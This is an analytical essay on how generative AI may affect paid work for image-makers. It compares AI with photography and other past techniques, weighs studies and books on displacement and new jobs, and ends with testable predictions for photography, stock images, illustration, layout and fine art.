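Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large image marketplace after it began to accept AI-generated pictures. People with image generators started selling there in large numbers, and the number of pictures for sale rose sharply. Buyers bought more and had more variety to choose from. The number of sellers who did not use AI fell.

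A market can grow while its existing sellers lose business, as happened with photographs and miniatures. If sales of AI pictures rise by more than the site's total sales, sellers who don't use AI must be selling fewer pictures than before.

The number of human sellers who left overstates the harm in some ways and understates it in another. Many people upload the same photographs to several stock sites and earn very little from any of them, so some who left may have lost little income. Others may have started to use AI and would then count as newcomers. But the number leaves out any photographer who stays on the site and sells half as many pictures. To measure the loss properly, we would need to know what each seller earned before and after, across all the sites they used.

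Even a complete record of sales would miss most of the growth in pictures, because a shopkeeper who makes 20 versions of a poster with a chatbot buys nothing from an artist or a stock site. Economists would count this as substitution if the shopkeeper would otherwise have paid a designer, and as pure gain if the shop would have had no poster. If people made a million such pictures and one in a hundred replaced a paid commission, designers and illustrators would lose 10,000 commissions, and the public would gain 990,000 pictures that nobody would have paid for. If one in ten did, they would lose 100,000 commissions. Nobody has a good estimate of that share. The freelance studies give only part of it, because they count the requests that disappeared but not the pictures that people made instead.

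## How well do the earlier cases predict generative AI's effects?

Nobody knows what share of AI pictures replace paid work, so people often argue from history instead. The usual argument goes like this:

1. Photography, a cheap technique, replaced a narrow trade, miniature painting.
2. The public then bought far more pictures than before.
3. New occupations grew up around photographs and employed more people than the old trade had.
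4. Generative AI also makes pictures cheap, so it will do the same.

The first three claims are roughly true of photography. The fourth follows only if the first three hold for cheap techniques in general, or if AI resembles photography in whatever made the jobs grow.

### Does each step hold?

Photography did its worst damage to a small group, the miniature painters. Edinburgh lost nine of its twelve in thirty years, but it had more portrait painters in 1880 than in 1840. One reason the damage was limited is that a camera in 1850 could make only monochrome pictures of whatever was in front of it. An image generator can imitate photographs, ink drawings, oil paintings and logos, and similar models write text and code. Demirci and colleagues found that clients of one freelance site cut their requests for writing and coding as well as for images. A miniaturist who lost his sitters in 1850 could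 colour photographs, but an illustrator who turns to copywriting today will be competing with AI there too.

The earlier cases best support the prediction that demand will grow. The public bought many more photographs, publishers printed bigger newspapers after the Linotype, and printing employment grew for thirteen years after PageMaker. The number of pictures is certainly growing again. But a miniaturist finished about 100 portraits a year, and someone with an image generator can make 100 pictures in an afternoon, so sales would have to grow enormously to keep as many people in work.

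The claim about new occupations is weakest outside photography. The number of photographers grew for decades, but forty years after PageMaker's release, the number of desktop publishers had fallen to a few thousand. The number of graphic designers did grow, though partly because of the web.

### The argument from photography

*Can Computers Create Art?* (Hertzmann, 2018) gives the fullest optimistic account. Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe Research, accepts that photography largely replaced older kinds of portrait, and quotes a photographer who said in 1863 that it had "killed portraiture especially". But he thinks the later gains were larger, because everyone could own pictures and painters found new styles. In his other main example, animation, Disney gave up hand-drawn films and retrained many of its animators to work in 3D, and computer animators now work in games, television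 and visual effects as well as cinema. He concludes that new techniques remove some roles and create many more, which people at the time cannot foresee.

Animation is better evidence than photography about displaced workers, since many of the same people moved to computer animation. However, Hertzmann gives no figures, and he stresses that computer animation needs skilled animators for almost every detail, so the case is evidence about techniques that still require a lot of paid labour. His claim that technology causes no net unemployment is about the whole economy, and it can be true even when displaced workers do badly, as AT&T's switchboard operators did.

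Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, are more cautious about arguing from history, which they call a "famously cheap" move in writing about technology. They accept that photography wiped out the miniaturists. After comparing about twenty techniques, including the phonograph, the microphone and the smartphone, they find that people who resisted were "usually right about the local loss and wrong about the total loss". They expect AI to bring the largest expansion of creative labour in the history of cultural production.

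The local half of this claim fits the record, but the evidence for the other half mostly counts pictures and songs instead of paid work. Woodbridge and O'Hare point out, for example, that people now take more photographs on a single Sunday than in the whole nineteenth century, but nobody pays for most of them. They also say that 33,000 people in Paris lived off photography and its supplies in 1861. That is eleven times Jay's count of photographers in England and Wales that year, and it is hard to believe without a better source. Their pattern can end in three ways, in which the old craft dies, survives on a levy, or coexists with the new one. Almost any outcome would fit, so we can't use the pattern to predict which to expect.

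Some writers doubt that generative AI will affect art as photography did. Frank (2021), in *The Work of Art in an Age of Mechanical Generation*, says art absorbed the camera, but that a system able to follow written requests would let customers get pictures without an artist. Such systems reached the public a year later. Álvarez-Teleña and Díez-Fernández (2026), in *Advances in Art*, argue that generative AI differs from earlier inventions "in kind" because it acts as an agent rather than a tool. Even so, they expect artists to respond as the Impressionists did, by doing what the machine cannot.

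Painters could specialise in what the camera did badly because its weaknesses lasted. For more than half a century after 1839, photographers generally had to add colour by hand. Image generators garbled lettering in 2022 but could produce legible text by 2025, and three years is too short for an artist to build a career on such a weakness.

### The argument from lost crafts

In *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023), Newton and Dhole, computer scientists at Emory University, prefer to compare AI with the factory. Factory owners broke artisans' work into simple steps and paid workers for their time instead of their skill. Newton and Dhole fear that businesses will get nearly free images while commercial artists lose work they spent years learning to do. They concede that comic-book studios, and workshops painting landscapes for furniture stores, had split art into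 steps long before AI. But with AI, anybody can produce pictures without the money to staff a studio.

In Langdon Winner's account, the Chicago manufacturer Cyrus McCormick installed iron-moulding machines in the 1880s that saved no money but helped him get rid of a union. Brown draws a similar lesson from typesetting. During a strike that began in 1947 and lasted nearly two years, Chicago publishers had clerical staff set their newspapers on special typewriters. The pages looked uneven, and the publishers printed them anyway. Brown thinks that automation usually takes over some of a job's tasks and cheapens the rest, and that exaggerated claims about a machine can hold down wages before the machine works.

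The factory comparison does not hold for new jobs, because factories needed thousands of less skilled workers, while an image generator needs hardly anyone beyond its engineers and the people who label data and check results. So AI could be worse than the factory for workers as a group, even if it spares them factory conditions. Brown's history also supports the optimists, because publishers enlarged their newspapers after the Linotype arrived, and union printers ran the machines.

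Newton and Dhole also mention a trend that favours artisans. A 2012 report put the world market for artisan goods at $32 billion, after growth of more than 8 per cent a year since 2002. Some buyers clearly pay extra for handmade things. But the figure covers every kind of craft in every country and does not show how many makers earn a living.

### Why photography comes up so often

Looking only at cases that turned out well makes the effects of technology seem better than they are. Photography is a popular example partly because it became an art. Silhouette cutters also lost their trade to the camera, but few people draw lessons from them. Woodbridge and O'Hare estimate that talking pictures destroyed about 22,000 jobs in American cinema orchestras, a much less famous case.

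Barnett's four machines are a fairer sample because they aren't remembered for making new art possible. Only the Linotype clearly expanded its market in time to help the workers. Four cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but one in four is far from what optimists suggest, which is that such growth is the rule.

The prediction depends as much on the end date as on the case chosen. Photography's effect on work looks best around 1900, after fifty years of growth and before studios closed in large numbers. A person choosing a career in 1840 would have cared more about the next twenty years. By 1861 photography employed thousands of people, but few of them could have been former miniature painters.

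Hertzmann begins his account of photography with Delaroche's claim that painting was dead, and Oppenlaender (2024), in *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation*, repeats it from Hertzmann. Woodbridge and O'Hare recognise that Delaroche probably never said it. The anecdote supports the optimistic story by making today's worried illustrators look foolish, because a famous pessimist of 1839 turned out to be wrong.

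Pessimists also choose cases that support their view. They most often cite handloom weavers, who lost work to machines, but employment in American cotton mills grew for over a century as cloth became cheaper. Neither side's examples can settle the question, so it is more useful to ask why the outcomes differed and how AI compares on each of those factors.

### Who does the work, the customer or a professional?

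Photographers prospered because their customers could not do the work themselves. A simple inequality shows why this matters. Let F be a professional's fee, H the number of hours customers would need to make the picture themselves, w the value of one of those hours, and Q the extra value of the professional's version. Customers should hire the professional when

F < w × H + Q

Suppose a designer charges $300 for a poster and a shopkeeper's time is worth $40 an hour. If the shopkeeper needs 100 hours to learn to draw and lay out a poster, making it costs $4,000 in time, so the shopkeeper hires the designer. If a generator cuts this to one hour, the shopkeeper will hire the designer only if the professional poster is worth at least $260 more than the generated one. The figures are invented, but when any generator removes most of the hours, the designer depends on customers valuing the higher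 quality of professional work.

In 1850, people who wanted to make their own portraits had to buy a camera and learn to coat plates with chemicals. The Kodak removed most of that difficulty in 1888. Generative AI also makes it easier for customers to do the work themselves, so the Kodak is a closer precedent for it than the daguerreotype. Studios kept growing through the 1890s, probably because a formal portrait was still clearly better than a snapshot. Illustrators have less of this advantage, because a commissioned illustration isn't always clearly better than a generated one.

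Some customers already use AI instead of hiring people. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five of whom said AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. The question covered all kinds of work and did not measure how much of it had shifted to AI.

Typing followed the same pattern without ruining the economy. The economist David Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that few people used keyboards in the past, whereas now everybody does and fewer people have jobs that consist only of typing. He called this a very big change that the economy managed. The change was harder on people who typed or set type for a living.

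Hertzmann would reply that an artist still chooses the idea, adjusts the settings and selects the best result. That described AI art well in 2018, when users had to run the software repeatedly to get anything good, and it still describes ambitious work. But many clients only need a competent picture quickly, and they can now ask the software for one in a sentence.

### Can the machine do the new tasks as well?

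Photography created work that the camera could not do, such as colouring and retouching. Image generators also created work at first, such as writing good prompts and repairing badly drawn hands. Oppenlaender describes prompting as a craft that people learned from one another online and had to relearn whenever a company updated its model. He adds that some complained that newer models made prompting too easy.

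Correcting AI pictures has a similar problem. If an illustrator who used to spend ten hours on a drawing now spends twenty minutes correcting a generated one, clients would have to order thirty times as many pictures to keep the same illustrators busy. They would also have to keep paying for corrections that the next model might make unnecessary.

Office work shows that a tool can help an occupation for decades and then hurt it. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) cites research linking new technology to the growth of American clerical jobs between 1940 and 1980. Since 1990, the share of workers in secretarial and back-office jobs has fallen by more than half. An early rise in jobs for people who use AI tools would therefore be weak evidence that those jobs will last.

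Some new tasks are safer because they do not consist of making pictures. Somebody still has to agree a brief with a difficult client, attend a church ceremony with a camera, or take responsibility when packaging breaks the law. But these tasks probably won't multiply as the number of pictures grows, since a client who orders ten versions of a poster instead of two still needs only one meeting.

### Learning from the people it competes with

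Daguerre needed nothing from miniature painters to make his process work, but AI companies trained image generators on vast numbers of pictures by artists and photographers, often without asking them. Newton and Dhole object to this, while Oppenlaender notes that defenders appeal to fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

Specialists face harder competition from generative AI than they did from photography. No photographer in 1850 could sell a portrait in the manner of the miniaturist Sir William Ross, but a client who admires an illustrator's style can now ask a generator for something close to it. This weakens a protection the illustrator might have had.

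It also gives the incumbents a claim to payment that miniaturists never had. Woodbridge and O'Hare think musicians found the best way to use such a claim, and they conclude that levies work and bans fail. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped making records and held out for 27 months until the record companies agreed to pay a royalty on each disc into a fund for unemployed members. A successor to that fund still spends several million dollars a year on live concerts. Members of the British Musicians' Union tried to ban synthesisers in 1982 and failed.

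The musicians were in a stronger bargaining position than illustrators are. Record companies needed them to make new recordings, whereas AI companies already have copies of the pictures they trained on. Illustrators would probably need a court or a legislature to force a settlement. Such a settlement has some support. Of the roughly 10,000 people who responded through the British government's online consultation, 88 per cent wanted AI companies to license work in every case. Respondents chose to take part, so this reflects creators' views rather than the public's.

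A levy might also pay each person very little. If a fund split $5 million a year among 22,000 people, the number who lost jobs in cinema orchestras, each would get less than $230 a year. Such a fund could keep some concerts going but could not replace a wage.

### How much demand is still unmet?

In 1840 most families had never owned a realistic picture of anyone. Almost everyone in a rich country now carries a camera, and so many people take pictures with their phones that worldwide shipments of compact cameras fell by 97 per cent between 2010 and 2021, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare. Most people now have pictures, but they may lack ones made to order, such as a logo for a market stall or illustrations for a family story.

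Newton and Dhole think cheap images could help small businesses reach more customers. This demand is real, but most of it comes from people who would never have paid a professional much. People with little money also bought shilling portraits, but they were still paying a photographer.

Generative AI may produce more than the public wants, as it has in music. The streaming service Deezer was receiving about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by April 2026, or 44 per cent of all uploads. Woodbridge and O'Hare report that these tracks attracted only 1 to 3 per cent of listening, and that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Demand for images may be different, because a company needs a new picture for each advertisement while a listener can replay an old song. Goldberg and Lam found that buyers bought more when a stock site accepted AI pictures.

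The market for pictures could become saturated, as the market for cotton cloth did. Deming and colleagues contrast food, of which people can only eat so much, with health care, which people want more of as they get richer. Pictures are probably more like food, because people have limited attention to give them, and that attention does not grow when pictures get cheaper.

### How fast do prices and jobs change?

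Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years. They find that this decline is 54 times faster than the fall in electricity prices in the century up to 1973.

Nineteenth-century prices fell much more slowly. Finney's miniatures cost nearly fifty times as much as a carte de visite. If we spread that gap over the 18 years between Daguerre's announcement and the carte's arrival in England, the price of a portrait fell by about 19 per cent a year. At Epoch's rate, the same fall takes about 18 months. The labour needed to compose a newspaper page fell by less than 3 per cent a year between 1896 and 1926.

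The comparison has weaknesses besides Finney's century-old price. According to Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Epoch's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. None covers images. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the study doesn't track the average price users pay. Other estimates of the price decline are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, and cites research in which the cost fell 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and only threefold on another.

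For most customers, though, the cost of computing hardly matters. If a picture costs four cents to generate, a 13-fold fall in that cost saves the shopkeeper less than four cents, far less than an hour of work costs. Cheaper computing will affect image-makers mainly by improving the results, such as by letting a model generate twenty versions and reject the bad ones, or make a film instead of a still.

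A bigger difference is how soon customers could do the work themselves. Few of photographers' customers could do so in the 49 years between Daguerre's announcement and the Kodak. When designers took up image generators in 2022, their clients could use the same tools from the start.

Deming and colleagues measure how quickly American jobs have changed since 1880. They divide all jobs into about 20 groups and add up how many percentage points each group's share of employment changed over a decade, regardless of direction. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of employment, which adds 1.7 points, and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 per cent, which adds 1.4. On this measure, which they call churn, 1940 to 1970 was the most disruptive period, and 1990 to 2017 was the calmest in nearly 150 years, even though it included the spread of the web.

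Marginal Revolution's *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024) summarizes work by economists who infer that AI's effects will take decades. Twenty years after Edison's light bulb, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting. But people can use image generators without installing new wiring, and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users less than four years after its release, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. The economists also saw signs that change had sped up after the pandemic, though the summary adds that it was still too early to distinguish an AI revolution from the shock of COVID.

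Churn is also too coarse a measure to show what happens to image-makers. If every graphic designer on an American payroll changed occupation, churn would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Small trades can collapse while churn across the economy stays low, as the rates below show.

| Group | Period | Fall per decade |
|---|---|---|
| American farm workers, as a share of jobs | 1880–1980 | 20–25% |
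| American office workers, as a share of jobs | 2012–22 | 22% |
| Miniature painters in Edinburgh | 1840–70 | 37% |
| Workers in American specialist prepress shops | 1987 to about 2007 | 40% |
| American desktop publishers | 2016–25 | 72% |
| American graphic designers on payrolls, if the latest fall continued | 2024–25 | 23% or 55% |

The last row has two figures because the government pools its surveys, which leaves it unclear whether the 7.7 per cent fall took one year or three. If it took one year, the same rate would remove 55 per cent of the jobs in a decade. If it took three, the figure would be 23 per cent, about the same as for office workers. Deming and colleagues are probably right that the whole economy will change over decades, but a designer could lose a career much sooner.

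### Predictions that could turn out wrong

What carries over from the earlier cases depends on conditions that differ between kinds of picture.

**Portrait and event photography.** Customers who want a record of an event such as a wedding will keep paying photographers to be there. A portrait for a work profile only has to look like the person, and people can generate one from phone snapshots, so studios that depend on such portraits will probably lose business. This loss may not show up in the total number of photographers, because amateurs keep joining the trade.

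Newton and Dhole report that stock image sites usually pay the photographer 15 to 40 per cent of each licence fee. If sites keep accepting AI pictures, they should sell more images while paying less to people who use no AI. If buyers then find it easier to generate their own pictures, the sites will shrink too. Of the groups in this report, stock photographers most resemble the miniaturists, because their customers seldom care who made the picture.

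**Commercial illustration.** Clients who just need a picture that fits, such as for a calendar or a blog post, will switch to AI, starting with the cheapest commissions. Illustrators whose names help to sell a book should keep their work for longer. Portrait painters likewise lost work to photography but kept their richer customers. A law requiring AI companies to pay for the styles they imitate would slow the change and might give illustrators some income from it.

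If software can turn a text into a finished page that needs no correction, layout will become a small part of other people's jobs, as typing did. Graphic designers would then lose work, as desktop publishers did. Designers who decide what a company should look like, or who design apps, should do better, although AI may learn to do more of that work too.

**Fine art.** If buyers pay for a connection with a particular person, cheap pictures do little harm to fine artists. Frank notes that a painting loses nearly all its value when experts decide that Rembrandt did not paint it, although the painting itself is unchanged. An AI portrait sold for $432,500 in 2018, but it was a novelty made by a well-known group, so its price is weak evidence of what people would pay for pictures they don't connect with anyone. AI threatens fine artists indirectly, because many support themselves with commercial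 work. Handmade pictures may also come back into fashion, but few painters made a living from the miniature revival of the 1890s.

The signs below would separate a right prediction from a wrong one.

| Field | Evidence for the prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait and event photography | Spending per wedding holds steady while spending on business portraits falls | Couples hire fewer photographers per 100 weddings |
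| Stock images | A site's sales rise while its payments to people who upload no AI pictures fall | Those payments hold steady for three years |
| Commercial illustration | Publishers commission fewer illustrations per new title, and the lowest fees disappear first | Requests for illustration on freelance sites return to their level before 2022, relative to manual work |
| Layout | Fewer than about 183,000 American graphic designers on payrolls in May 2028 | More than 198,000 in May 2028 |
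| Fine art | Pictures with no known human maker resell for a small fraction of comparable human work | Buyers pay similar prices for both |

The layout test uses May 2028 because that estimate will be the first to share no survey rounds with the one for May 2025. The lower figure is the number of designers left if their number falls by another 7.7 per cent over those three years. A recession could cause the same fall, so the count needs to be compared with the number of marketing jobs that AI affects less, such as organising trade fairs. If those jobs fell just as fast, the fall in designers would be weak evidence of AI's effect.
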